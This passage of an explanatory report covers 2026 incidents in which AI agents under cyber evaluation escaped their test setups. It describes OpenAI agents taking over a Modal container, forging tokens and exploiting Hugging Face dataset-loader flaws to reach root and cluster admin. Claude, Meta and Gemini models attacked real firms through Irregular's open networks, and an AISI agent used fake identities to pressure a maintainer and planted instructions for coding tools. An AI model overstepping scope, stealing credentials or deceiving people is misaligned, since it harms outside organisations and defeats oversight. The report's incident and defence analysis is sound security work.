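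Agents also used the container to store files. On the morning of 12 July, they started scanning a full Hugging Face dataset from it. Later that day, an agent inside the container used a forged access token to download a private 731-megabyte CyberGym file from a Hugging Face user's account. A few hours later, agents fetched the same file into OpenAI's own environment through the package proxy. By then they already had a copy on a machine that OpenAI did not control and could not search or wipe.

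The address had no connection with OpenAI, so Hugging Face saw traffic from a hosting company with many customers. Blocking that company's addresses would have cut off its legitimate users too. Logs that Hugging Face recovered from the container helped investigators reconstruct the attack.

At 22:59 on 12 July, agents connected the Modal container to Hugging Face's private network. The evening before, they had taken a key for the company's VPN, which gives staff computers an encrypted connection to internal systems, from one of its clusters. They used the key to enrol the container as if it were a Hugging Face machine, and less than two hours later they were downloading the company's private source code over the VPN. Hugging Face allowed access to those repositories only from certain networks, and the container could now connect from one of them.

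According to Hugging Face's summary, the external sandbox had no direct network path to the company's cluster. This and OpenAI's account can both be true, because the VPN opened a path to the source code and because the summary may describe the container as the agents first found it. Hugging Face lacked a check on the device. A VPN that admits any machine with a valid key cannot distinguish an employee's laptop from a stranger's container. Requiring an administrator to approve each new device would have blocked the container until it was approved.

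### Other services used the same way

The Modal container was the most useful of several hosted services that the agents turned into relays or storage. The earliest was a relay they set up on 26 May on Hugging Face Spaces, which hosts small web applications that users upload. Within 20 minutes, the agents had used that relay to publish a second one under a different user's account.

That second step took them further from OpenAI's control. WebCache could detect a request to the first Space but could not block or record the Space's own requests by destination. The Hugging Face Spaces worked as designed, running the code their apparent owner had uploaded.

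In July the agents stored files in a public registry, where developers download container images and software packages. OpenAI calls the company behind it Organization 1. Swarm traces reports that agents uploaded vulnerable images to Docker Hub, which may be the same registry. At 18:14 on 9 July, agents found a user's credentials for the registry in a public archive of a text-sharing site, and 45 minutes later they uploaded their first image. They used the account until 13 July to store stolen credentials, responses from other services and attack code.

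Unlike the Modal container, the registry account gave the agents a way back into OpenAI's network. Package proxies fetch files from public registries, so anything the agents uploaded could enter the isolated environment as an ordinary download. Both the substitute CyberGym image and the Ruby package that agents used to take over the package server on 13 July came from this account. OpenAI found no harm to Organization 1's data or systems beyond the misuse of that one account. The agents did not need a flaw in the registry because the user had failed to protect a password. A second login factor or expiring credentials would have made the leaked copy useless.

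Public web tools needed no account. OpenAI names text-sharing sites, services that record incoming requests and services that take screenshots of web pages, and says none of these involved compromising a platform or an account. One kind of site displays whatever content a link carries, and a screenshot service opens pages in its own browser and runs any code in them. By combining the two, an agent that could only load pages could run a small program in the service's browser and get the result back as a picture. OpenAI's record shows agents doing this at scale from 08:46 on 9 July. In one case the picture contained cloud credentials that they had extracted from Hugging Face.

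The same tools left stolen material in public. Agents broke their programs into fragments and stored them behind almost a million shortened links, from which the Swarm traces researchers reassembled more than 80,000 pieces of attack code. Some contained Hugging Face access keys. The links were still public when the researchers reported them, more than two months after the attack. Hugging Face confirmed that the code matched its own findings and that it had revoked the keys in July, but it had not known about the links. OpenAI's responders also had to preserve and then get removed the public files of the registry account they found on 20 July. Victims can deal with copies on services they don't know about only by revoking every credential the intruder touched, which works wherever the copies are.

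### Modal's position and the controls it recommends

Modal maintains that its platform was not compromised. It also says that customers can open a sandbox to unauthenticated traffic but that this is never the default, so someone must have chosen the setting.

For anything exposed to the public internet, the company recommends requiring authentication, accepting connections only from listed addresses, restricting outbound traffic to what the application needs, and treating all user code and input as untrusted. The customer had partly followed the last recommendation by running submitted code in a sandbox.

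The other three would have held up differently against these agents. A login would have kept out strangers who came across the endpoint, but the agents were collecting leaked credentials from all over the web and had a CyberGym key. A list of permitted addresses would have stopped them even with a valid key, as long as the list covered only the customer's own harness. If both of those had failed, agents could have run programs in the container, but restricting outbound traffic would still have kept them from sending requests onward, downloading the 731-megabyte file or joining Hugging Face's network.

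Customers have the least reason to set up the third control, the outbound restriction. It mostly protects other people, whereas authentication protects customers' own data and keeps strangers from running up their bill. The restriction can also break the application if the allowlist omits a destination the application needs. Modal does not state its default for outbound traffic, but its recommendation to restrict that traffic implies that customers have to do so themselves.

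### Whether isolation is the right test

OpenAI and Modal apply much the same test, which is whether an intruder got past the host's own boundary. On 28 July OpenAI said that it had found no other activity on the scale of the Hugging Face intrusion, which had involved a "platform-level compromise". The test matters because a failure of Modal's isolation could have exposed many customers' data at once. But the Modal container, the registry and the screenshot services all pass it, even though Hugging Face's losses came through them.

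Isolation protects a sandbox's host and its other tenants from the code inside. Protecting everyone else on the internet requires limits on what that code can send, and the sandbox run by Modal's customer seems to have had none. The agents could attack Hugging Face from inside the container, so whether they had broken out of it made no difference to the company.

There is a fair case for leaving this to customers. Modal sells general-purpose computing, and most programs have good reasons to contact the internet, such as installing packages or calling other services. A host cannot tell from outside which requests a customer intends, and inspecting them all would be expensive and intrusive. Dubach would assign controls by ownership, making the owner of an evaluation responsible for the model, the tools and the initial environment, the infrastructure provider responsible for isolation within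 its services, and the affected third party responsible for its own detection and response. This scheme leaves out Modal's customer, who mattered most in this case but was not running OpenAI's evaluation, providing the infrastructure or the target.

The Berkeley researcher wants developers to supply formal guarantees, meaning mathematical proofs, that an AI cannot attack or exploit their software. Such proofs would help a great deal with the flaws in the package proxy. They would have done little for the Modal server, because its author had designed it to run strangers' code, and proving that it did so correctly would have left the endpoint just as open. His other demand, that evaluations be better controlled, applies more directly to the Modal server.

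An application that accepts programs from unauthenticated visitors and can contact any address is a public relay, even if its owner didn't intend that. A host such as Modal could detect this combination without reading anyone's code, because it knows both settings for every sandbox it runs. It could block outbound traffic by default whenever a customer opens a sandbox to unauthenticated visitors, and require the customer to list the destinations it needs. This would inconvenience some legitimate applications, such as teaching sites where anyone may run a program that fetches data from the web. Their owners would have to write a list, which is little work compared with the rebuilding and credential changes Hugging Face had to do.

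## Hugging Face's dataset workers: uploaded files that ran as code

From the container at Modal, the agents got into Hugging Face's internal systems through the service that previews uploaded datasets. Hugging Face shows the first rows of a dataset on its web page and lets visitors search the contents. To do this, programs called workers read the uploaded files in containers on one of the company's production clusters. Anyone with an account can upload a dataset, and a request for its preview makes a worker open it.

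A worker that follows the instructions in strangers' files is in effect a code-execution service, even though reading a file sounds safer than running a program. Chizhik (2026), in *Hugging Face Hacked*, argues that anyone who processes outside data needs the same controls as for a build server, a machine that compiles and tests code whenever programmers change it. That may be a low standard, since Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says in SC Media's *Hugging Face uses GLM 5.2 to investigate AI agent-driven cyberattack* that dataset pipelines and build systems both get almost no security scrutiny.

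### Fourteen leaked tokens

The agents needed an account to upload a dataset. On the morning of 10 July, one of them found 14 Hugging Face users' access tokens in a public dataset on the site. According to OpenAI, the agent confirmed that the tokens allowed uploads and posted them on the message board.

Hugging Face issues these tokens and hosted the dataset where they leaked, so it was well placed to search public datasets for them and revoke any it found. The owners could have limited the damage by using read-only tokens. Neither measure would have protected the workers for long, because anyone can open a free account. A service that accepts uploads from the public has to treat every file as hostile, whoever owns the account.

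### Two flaws in the data loader

In its first disclosure, on 16 July, Hugging Face attributed the break-in to two ways of running code during dataset processing. Its fuller timeline of 27 July, which Schneier quotes, revised this to one flaw that ran code and one that only revealed files. Both were in the same loader, the part of the worker that reads a dataset according to the configuration its author supplies.

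The first flaw involved HDF5, a file format popular in science for storing large sets of numbers. An HDF5 file can name another file that holds its numbers, which is convenient for large raw recordings. The agents uploaded a dataset that named a file on the worker's own disk. The worker had permission to read that file, so it returned the contents as if they were the first rows of the dataset.

The agents first tried to use SSRF to make the worker fetch data from the cloud provider's metadata service. Elastic, a security-monitoring software company, notes that the loader's allowlist of web addresses blocked these attempts. But the allowlist covered only remote destinations, as the IT company noze explains in *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, and the agents switched to local files. The loader could have rejected any file that refers to another file, since a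 preview rarely needs one. Opening each upload in a sandbox with no other sensitive data would have been a stronger control, because it would also protect against references in formats that nobody has thought to check.

The second flaw was of a type called template injection. A template is text with gaps that a program fills in, and the template language Jinja2 evaluates expressions in those gaps. The loader applied Jinja2 to part of the dataset's configuration, which the dataset's author writes. The author could therefore include an expression that reached the underlying Python and ran commands on the worker.

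Jinja2 has a restricted mode meant to keep templates away from the rest of Python. According to trackr.live's *The Hugging Face Breach Is a Dataset-Pipeline RCE Wearing an AI Costume*, Hugging Face was already using that mode in transformers, its library for running models, for the templates that format conversations. Leaving it off is an easy mistake, and SGLang, another program for running models, made it with templates stored in model files. Jinja2 has also had a flaw that affected programs rendering untrusted templates, so the safest loader would have treated the configuration as plain text.

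On the afternoon of 11 July the agents found a third weakness, which gave them less. An HDF5 file malformed in a different way made the worker read past the end of its allocated memory and return a small piece of the adjacent memory. Checking references and restricting templates would not have prevented this. The remaining protection is to keep secrets out of the memory of the process that opens untrusted files.

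### Secrets in the worker's environment

The agents uploaded their first working HDF5 file at 04:35 UTC on 11 July, and three minutes later a worker exposed its environment variables. These are settings that the cluster passes to a program when it starts, and developers often store passwords and tokens there instead of in the code. Linux also presents a program's environment variables as a file, so anyone who can make the program read files of their choice can read any passwords stored there.

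By 05:04 the worker's credentials for Hugging Face and for its cloud storage were on the agents' message board. No agent had yet run a command at Hugging Face, and for many purposes none needed to, because a stolen credential can be used from another machine. One agent running on GPT-5.6 Sol used a worker's credential from the board to read ten protected rows of a dataset for evaluating models. To Hugging Face's systems, the request appeared to come from its own dataset service.

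A worker doesn't need to hold credentials like these. A trusted program outside the sandbox can fetch the uploaded file, hand it to the worker and collect the result. Tailscale, which supplied Hugging Face's VPN, recommends a proxy that adds the credential to each request in transit, so the program making the request never has it. Tailscale sells such a proxy, but the design doesn't depend on its product.

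Restricting where a credential works also helps. According to the security company Anzenna, Hugging Face protected two of its databases differently. The platform's main database accepted connections only from listed sources, and the agents' two attempts to reach it timed out. The dataset service's internal database relied on a fixed password, which was in the worker's environment. The agents read from that database but did not change it. According to noze, Hugging Face's network records rule out bulk copying.

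### From one worker to other clusters

At 16:07 on 11 July, agents used the template flaw to run their first command on a worker. They then installed a small program that fetched new instructions every five seconds and sent back results. Every worker ran the same loader, so the agents could repeat this on other workers. OpenAI eventually counted 41 workers on which its agents had run code.

The instructions and results passed through a public dataset on Hugging Face. An ordinary egress allowlist might not have stopped this, because dataset workers have to contact Hugging Face's platform. The worker's traffic could have gone through a proxy that only let it download the dataset it was processing. Running each file in a fresh container and destroying the container after the preview would also have removed the agents' program.

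The intrusion then spread from the worker to the machine running it. The metadata service answered requests from inside the workers' containers and gave out temporary credentials for the machine. Blocking containers from that service would have stopped this, and Hugging Face has since done so across the cluster. The company had some warning, since researchers had got into its systems through an uploaded model in 2024.

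These credentials were fairly limited. When an agent running on GPT-5.6 Sol used them to try to explore more of the cluster and read its secrets, the cluster denied the requests. Anzenna adds that the cloud provider denied every request that would have changed something. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who co-wrote the timeline, as saying that the agents had marked every destructive cloud request as a simulation. The denials therefore prevented no destruction, but they show that Hugging Face had set these permissions sensibly.

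An agent running on OpenAI's internal research model found a way round the limits. trackr.live's *Valid Credentials and Overbroad Grants* (2026) explains that the machine's credentials could obtain tokens for other software there, including a storage driver, which attaches disks to containers. The cluster's rules allowed the driver to create containers anywhere. By 19:53 the agents had started a container with access to the host's whole disk, which gave them root on the machine. OpenAI reports root access on at least one production machine, and noze describes a set of the agents' programs spread across eleven machines.

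The cluster's rules should not have let a storage driver create any containers, and the cluster should have refused to start one with that much access to its host. Kubernetes can refuse such containers through admission control, which checks each new container against a set of rules before starting it. SecureLayer7, a security company, thinks admission control would have blocked this step and left the agents with fewer privileges.

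The agents read an object in the cluster's stored secrets that contained 136 keys. One was the credential for a connector, software that links the clusters to the company's tool for managing access to them. Hugging Face had used the same credential for several clusters and had mistakenly configured the connector to belong to a built-in Kubernetes group whose members bypass all permission checks. According to trackr.live, the agents used this credential to gain administrator access to two clusters within a second of each other.

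Hugging Face dates this to 22:43 on 11 July, while OpenAI puts it around midnight. OpenAI also reports that the agent at first used its administrator-equivalent access only to take an inventory, which listed about 54 places it could connect to. Early on 12 July, in another cluster, which Hugging Face used for sandboxes, agents created a container with full access to its host. They had gone from running one command on one worker to controlling several clusters in under 13 hours.

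A separate credential for each cluster, with only the rights the connector needed, would have confined the agents to the first cluster. Letting each program read only its own keys would have kept the agents from getting most of the 136.

### What the other keys opened

The agents collected more kinds of credential than they needed, from the 136-key object and from other places in the clusters.

| Credential | What the agents did with it | Control that would have limited it |
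|---|---|---|
| VPN key | Connected the Modal container and others to the private network | A key that works once and soon expires |
| Key for signing identity tokens | Forged tokens that an internal storage service accepted | A separate service that signs tokens and never releases the key |
| Key for the company's GitHub application | Downloaded private source code and changed one repository | Read-only rights to listed repositories |
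| Tokens for the staff messaging platform | Confirmed that they worked | Short expiry and a list of permitted addresses |

Hugging Face had created the VPN key for machines that run automated tests. The key was reusable and long-lived, and Tailscale argues that it was unnecessary because such machines can prove their identity with short-lived credentials from the platform they run on. Tailscale also reports that the agents enrolled 181 machines with the key, while noze interprets 181 as the number of devices already on the network that the agents could reach. If Tailscale's account is right, limiting how many machines one key can enrol would have raised an alarm early. Tailscale found no vulnerability in its product but still thinks it should have been able to prevent the misuse.

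Early on 13 July, agents downloaded four private code repositories, including the complete history of one. Later that day they changed a private repository and opened a draft pull request (a proposal to merge new code). This triggered the repository's automated tests, which ran the agents' program, and the program made outbound network connections. Requiring a person to approve the tests before they run on a new proposal would have prevented this. The pull request was closed without being merged, and none of the agents' code reached production.

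The accounts of this episode are not fully consistent. noze writes that Hugging Face's review found no unauthorised commits or branches, but OpenAI describes a modified repository and a branch that somebody later deleted. The review may have covered only what remained afterwards. Anzenna says Hugging Face's rules for automated tests blocked a malicious build, which could be true of a later attempt.

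trackr.live argues that after the first code execution, nearly every step used credentials that the systems were built to accept or permissions that Hugging Face had already granted. noze agrees and calls the decisive faults ordinary misconfigurations. SANS Internet Storm Center recommends the usual remedy of giving machine accounts few rights and short-lived credentials. This is good advice, but an organisation with many clusters will always have some account with too many rights, and the dataset workers ran code from strangers' files where it could reach such accounts. If the workers had run on separate machines, with no credentials and no route to the production cluster, the same misconfigurations would have been much harder to exploit.

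### What the agents read

Hugging Face found that the agents had read five customer datasets. The datasets' names and files suggest they contained challenges and solutions from ExploitGym and CyberGym. The only customer records the agents read were operational data about searches people had run on the dataset server.

According to OpenAI's account, written a month later, agents copied a private 16-megabyte CyberGym archive and uploaded it, encrypted and in five parts, to a public dataset. They also put a few rows from a private dataset into a public one. OpenAI doesn't name the private datasets or say whether they are all among Hugging Face's five.

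Hugging Face itself lost more than its customers did. Besides the source code, the agents obtained passwords for production databases and dozens of keys for other companies' services. They stored some of this material in two public Hugging Face repositories during the evening of 11 July. SC Media's *Dead drops in public* presents a threat-intelligence team's analysis of the repositories. The team retrieved 510 files, including 55 configuration records from the cluster, a cloud credential that was still valid when the agents uploaded it, and a database credential with no expiry date.

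Deleting the repositories did not remove every copy of the stolen material, because Hugging Face sends uploaded files to VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service whose subscribers could still read them. The team reported the credentials to the affected party. It noticed that the agents' tools could search disk backups and startup records throughout a cloud account, which was far more access than they needed to find benchmark answers. An outsider who found those repositories at the time could have used the same credentials for any purpose.

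Hugging Face found no sign that the agents had altered the public models, datasets or applications that its customers rely on. The evidence is strong for container images and software packages, because the company compared cryptographic fingerprints of the published files with the expected values. However, agents did write to public datasets to store files. They may have created those datasets themselves, or the datasets may have belonged to the owners of the leaked tokens.

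### Detection over a weekend

The timeline covers about 17,600 actions that Hugging Face could recover, from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 on 13 July, when the company had cut off the agents' network access. noze gives the daily counts:

| Day in July | Actions | Main activity |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 3,779 | Taking over the Modal container |
| 10 | 1,135 | Reconnaissance |
| 11 | 7,677 | Breaking into workers and clusters |
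| 12 | 3,892 | Using stolen credentials on internal systems |
| 13 | 1,130 | Copying data out, last attempts to keep access |

Nearly 5,000 of the actions came before any worker had disclosed a secret, so the total overstates how much Hugging Face's own systems had to detect. Forlini reports that most of the actions also failed. But the count includes only the actions Hugging Face could recover.

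The busiest day, 11 July, was a Saturday. About 58 hours passed between the first disclosed secrets and the last recorded action. On 16 July, Hugging Face said the language model it uses to sort security alerts had flagged the compromise "earlier this week", which suggests Monday 13 July.

Later accounts are more critical of Hugging Face's alerting. According to noze, several monitoring tools produced signals during the attack, but nobody connected them because the system did not raise their severity. techtrenches.dev's *The Guardrail Is Now Part of the Attack* reports instead that the AI system did connect the signals but failed to alert the on-call team. Either way, the alerts were not urgent enough to bring in a person over the weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day.

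Some signs could be caught without a language model. Elastic recommends an alert whenever a worker that only reads data starts a command line or a download tool. Such a rule could have caught the use of the template flaw at 16:07 on Saturday. It would probably have missed the file disclosure eleven and a half hours earlier, because the worker was only reading a file, which is normal for it.

Planting fake credentials as decoys would have helped with that earlier step. SANS, a security-training organisation, observes that the agents' early probes were individually too weak to trigger escalation. It recommends decoys because agents cannot easily tell them from real credentials. Nobody has a legitimate reason to use a decoy, so a single attempt is a reliable alarm. The agents routinely tested the credentials they found, so one decoy in a worker's environment could have exposed them on Saturday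 morning.

### Forensics with an open-weight model

Hugging Face then had to reconstruct thousands of actions, many of them encoded. It first sent the logs to commercial models through their providers' APIs. The analysis required submitting real attack commands and asking what they did, and the providers' safeguards blocked many of these requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The July disclosure did not identify the models, but the later timeline names Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which refused a large part of the work.

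Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) made by the Chinese company Z.ai. It ran a compressed version on its own servers to decode the agents' programs, rebuild the sequence of events and list the credentials the agents had touched. According to noze, a plain search of the logs found only a quarter of the secrets that the team recovered after decoding the material. Without the decoding, Hugging Face would not have known to replace the rest.

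Running the model locally also kept the stolen credentials inside the company. Hugging Face advises other defenders to choose and test a local model before they need it. It says its experience is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models, and it has reported the problem to the providers. An organisation could also ask a provider in advance to lift its filters, but SANS does not accept this as a substitute for a model that the organisation has already tested. An organisation can do both, but only the local model keeps working if the provider refuses or takes too long to decide.

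Language models make mistakes in this kind of work, and the material was unusually confusing. SANS describes logs full of the agents' own monologues, with benchmark code that resembled serious malware. Hugging Face could partly check the models' work by matching actions in the agents' logs against its own platform records.

No independent forensic investigation had confirmed Hugging Face's timeline when noze wrote about it. OpenAI's technical report later described the same two loader flaws, but OpenAI had also contributed to the timeline, so the accounts are not fully independent. The team that analyzed the two public repositories had no data from either company. The files it recovered show the agents moving from the metadata service to root on a host, and then exploiting the internal access tool, in the order that Hugging Face describes.

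### Repairs

Hugging Face closed both loader paths, rebuilt the compromised machines and replaced the credentials it knew the agents had touched, then began replacing others as a precaution. It tightened admission control on its clusters, hired outside forensic specialists and reported the intrusion to law enforcement. It advised its users to replace their access tokens and check their accounts for recent activity.

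Closing the two paths deals with the flaws that the agents used to read files and run commands. But software that reads complicated formats tends to have other flaws, such as the memory flaw the agents found in between. The block on the metadata service and the stricter admission control should protect better against these, because they limit what an intruder can reach from a worker however they got in. They don't protect passwords in the worker's own environment, which the agents obtained on 11 July without running any code.

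## Anthropic and Irregular: a test network that was connected to the internet

OpenAI's disclosure of 21 July led Anthropic to check whether its own models had done anything similar during cyber evaluations. Anthropic began searching its transcripts, the full records of past runs, on 23 July and by the next day had found three cases in which its Claude models had broken into real organisations. In all three, the models were working in practice networks supplied by Irregular, an outside evaluation company. Those networks had an open internet connection that neither company knew about, so the models did not need a zero-day to get out.

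### The exercises

Irregular tests AI models for their developers before release. According to Globes' *Israeli AI testing startup makes CNBC headlines*, Dan Lahav and Omer Nevo founded it in 2023 as Pattern Labs, and it has about 35 employees. It has worked on models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and with Google DeepMind.

The exercises were capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model had to break into a practice system to find a hidden string, the flag. Each exercise gave the model a fictional scenario, such as playing an employee who attacks their company's internal systems, but did not prescribe a method.

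According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the prompt, which Anthropic wrote, told the models that their environment was a simulation without internet access and set no limits on where they could look for the flag. As is usual in such tests, the models ran without the production classifiers but kept their safety training. Anthropic later reported that each run that went wrong involved between 10 and 34 hours of active work.

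### Three incidents in six runs

Anthropic examined 141,006 runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access and found three incidents, spread over six runs.

Four of the runs involved the same exercise, whose fictional target shared its name with a real company's website. Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the practice target, found the real company online and attacked it instead. The model took credentials for the company's applications and infrastructure and got into a database with several hundred rows of production data, which Anthropic considers the most serious damage of the three incidents. A later summary by Anthropic says the model also downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. In all four runs the model eventually recognised that the company was real, but that never made it stop. Irregular could have avoided the confusion over names by using one of the domain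 endings that internet standards reserve for testing and examples, which no real company can register.

Claude Mythos 5 caused the second incident. In the practice network, it found instructions telling a fictional company's new programmers to install a Python package whose name nobody had registered on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. Mythos 5 published a malicious package under that name and waited for the fictional company to install it. Anthropic thinks this may have been the exercise's intended solution. If so, the exercise was safe only on a closed network, because on an open one anyone could install the package.

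The package stayed on PyPI for about an hour before the registry's security systems removed it, and 15 outside machines installed and ran it. Anthropic believes that all 15 belonged to security companies that install new packages in sandboxes to check them for malware. One company's scanner, which had the same weakness as Hugging Face's dataset workers, leaked its credentials to the package, and Mythos 5 used them to get into that company's live database.

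The third incident involved an internal research model that could not reach its practice target. It scanned about 9,000 other targets on the internet and broke into one company's application. Anthropic lists two ordinary flaws there: a debugging page that exposed credentials, and SQL injection, in which an application passes a visitor's input to its database as a command. The model later found that the machine belonged to a cloud account with no connection to the exercise, concluded that the target was real, and stopped.

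Anthropic informed Irregular on 27 July and tried to contact all three organisations. The two it reached had not noticed the intrusions, the earliest of which dated from April.

### Why neither company noticed

Anthropic attributes the open connection to a "misunderstanding" with Irregular and does not say which company was supposed to close it. The division of work probably helped the mistake last, because Anthropic wrote the statement that there was no internet access, Irregular supplied the network, and a run could start without anyone checking the statement against the network.

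In the first exercise, the model's container could reach the internet directly. In the second, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 reached it with credentials it had discovered inside the exercise, about 30 actions into a run of almost 1,900. A quick connection test from the container would have revealed the first route but might have missed the second.

Reading transcripts could also have revealed the problem, but Anthropic generally reviewed only a sample of them, after the runs had ended. A random check of one transcript in a hundred would have had about a 6% chance of including any of the six bad runs among the 141,006. A rule that checked every run for connections to public addresses would have been far more likely to work, and it would not have required anyone to judge whether an attack looked realistic. Practice networks deliberately imitate real companies, so a reader could easily mistake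 a real target for an invented one.

In early April, Anthropic began a company-wide effort that moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and it set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that this work missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". A capable model inside a practice network could harm people outside it, even though the network contained only fictional companies and seemed to hold nothing an intruder would want to take.

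### One supplier, several developers

On 5 August Meta, another Irregular client, confirmed that a misconfiguration at Irregular had given one of its models internet access, and that the model exploited a vulnerability in another company's service. Pardesi and Dey (2026), in *Meta AI model accesses internet to hack into a company*, cite a report that the model was Muse Spark 1.1 and that it altered the company's internal environment. Irregular told them that the incident was the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had disclosed, and did not involve a sandbox escape. OpenAI also acknowledged in early August that a misconfigured test environment had let its models reach the internet. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) counts OpenAI among the three developers whose models compromised outside organisations while working with Irregular.

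Google's cases became public later. Willison quotes a report that Google's Gemini got into three companies' systems in May during a test that Irregular ran, once by guessing passwords and twice with credentials from a public repository. Google says the model stopped each intrusion when it determined that the company was real.

Irregular has not published a count of the incidents. On 7 August it declined to tell Martin whether the same fault had affected other clients (*Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*, 2026), and it published a postmortem a week later. In Blaze Media's *This team accidentally let AIs loose to attack companies* (2026), Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, complains that the postmortem's ambiguous language made several compromises sound like one. A total would have helped clients who had not yet searched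 their own records.

The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* calls this a problem in the evaluation supply chain rather than several independent model failures. That seems right about how the models got out, since a mistake at one small supplier exposed four developers' tests. The models' behavior once they were out varied a good deal, and Anthropic came to regard that behavior as a separate problem.

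### A wider search and a fourth incident

Anthropic's first review relied on AI agents to pick out the relevant transcripts, and the agents missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Anthropic found these runs in August while preparing transcripts for METR to examine. One of them contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’* reports that the model in that run accidentally disabled its practice target by giving it a network address that was already in use, which made the task impossible. The model tried and failed eight times to end the task. It then found a third party's machine, read a password from a file there and became administrator. It collected more credentials, changed settings to make access easier and viewed one person's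 personal information. Anthropic is less concerned about this incident than about the others, partly because the model had tried to quit. A working way to end the task would probably have prevented the intrusion, even with the internet connection open.

After this discovery Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from evaluations unrelated to hacking. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. Anthropic found the same four incidents and nothing else of similar or greater severity. The review, however, depended on Anthropic's own model to recognise misconduct by related models. METR has agreed to investigate independently, initially for eight weeks, with access to employees and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents.

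### Operational failure or biased reasoning

In July Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", meaning that the test set-up was more at fault than the models' dispositions. The models had instructions to attack, and the prompt stated that they had no internet access. They could therefore mistake real systems for part of the test, "arguably reasonably", as Anthropic put it.

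On 9 September Anthropic published a different assessment, in which it finds two faults in the models. One is biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify what it is doing. The other is recklessness, a tendency to keep pursuing a task even when doing so could cause harm. Anthropic also concedes that it should not have inferred what Claude believed from what Claude wrote about its beliefs.

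The new assessment rests mostly on experiments with Mythos 5. Anthropic took the output the model had seen at each step and showed it, one piece at a time, to fresh copies of the model. The copies judged 79% of the pieces to be evidence of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly drawn that conclusion in about 1% of its actions. The model was evidently able to recognise the real internet but seldom did so during the task.

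Anthropic then restarted the run from the point where the model was about to commit to publishing the package, and added evidence that the network was real. The share of restarts in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went on to act outside the sandbox stayed at roughly 45%. The model gave up the original route only when a message stated outright that the machine was on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated way to publish the package in 22% of restarts.

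Opus 4.7, by contrast, accepted that the company was real but assumed it was a permitted target, because it was reachable and had the right name. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. The internal research model did test whether the internet was real, wrongly decided that it had found a complete replica, and stopped once it saw its mistake. In most of Anthropic's restarts, however, it carried on, so Anthropic thinks it may have stopped the first time by luck.

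These experiments have weaknesses. Many began partway through a run that was already going wrong, and in some of them another model simulated the outside world's responses. Anthropic also used models to classify most of the results. It is more confident in comparisons between conditions, such as 11% versus 88%, than in any single rate.

The two explanations are compatible. Anthropic still believes that none of the incidents would have happened on a properly closed network, so the open connection is the fault to fix first. In the tests behind the September findings, Anthropic inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. Mythos 5 stopped at once in 90% of cases when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% when the reminder came three turns earlier. These runs had already gone astray, so a clear rule at the start might work better. Still, if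 the network fails, an evaluator cannot count on one sentence in a prompt to confine a model for 10 or more hours.

### The UK institute's open network

In the same month, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had an incident on a network that it had deliberately connected to the internet. It was comparing two practice networks by running seven models on them, 122 times in total. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the agents had internet access so that they could download tools and the test would reflect what a capable human attacker could do. AISI had also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. Virtual machines separated the agents from AISI's other systems, and no agent tried to break out of them.

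In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them across its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two across its 35 runs.

One agent took the most serious actions. It proposed malicious code to a public open-source project and used invented identities to press the maintainer to approve it, but the maintainer refused. The agent also sent files and messages to real people and planted instructions for AI coding tools to follow. Another agent left public messages on GitHub offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused the accounts it had left behind. OpenAI's agents had communicated through a shared package server in much the same way. Agents can communicate through any public site where they can post, so separate virtual machines do not keep them apart if all of them can write to the internet.

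AISI has found no resulting harm, though it says that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that this depended on people being careful. It discovered the activity on 28 July, three days after it began, when general security monitoring of its systems detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Within an hour it had ended every run and isolated the machines. AISI was not monitoring the evaluation itself as it ran, and accepts that doing so could have stopped the agents sooner.

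This incident weakens the idea that a false statement about internet access explains Mythos 5's behaviour, because AISI had made no mistake about its network. In some runs, however, a faulty prompt from AISI led the agent to think that the challenge had no solution within the rules. The prompt is only part of the explanation, because agents also overstepped in runs where they had the instructions they needed. AISI cannot yet say when the agents understood that they were dealing with real people.

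AISI's agents were active from 25 to 28 July, after OpenAI had already disclosed the Hugging Face attack. AISI acknowledges that it had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier models and was too slow to revisit that judgment. It now requires a specific justification for internet access. It is also adding network restrictions to its cyber exercises, monitoring that can block actions during a run, and checks that each task can be solved in the intended way.

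### Rules for outside evaluators

Anthropic had paused cyber evaluations of unreleased models while it reviewed its safeguards. On 31 August it announced what it had changed. A new classifier monitors internal evaluations. If a model tries to break out of its sandbox or unexpectedly obtains internet access, the classifier blocks the action before it takes effect, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also moved its high-risk cyber sandboxes to stronger isolation. It checked recent internal evaluations and found several misconfigured sandboxes that models had used, but found no case of this compromising outside systems.

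Anthropic also asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices. It follows the same practices itself and has resumed outside evaluations on these terms.

| Practice | What the evaluator should do | Bearing on the Irregular incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation | Allow no outside connection except to the model's API, keep API keys out of the environment, and verify this before every evaluation | A check of every route would have exposed the open connection |
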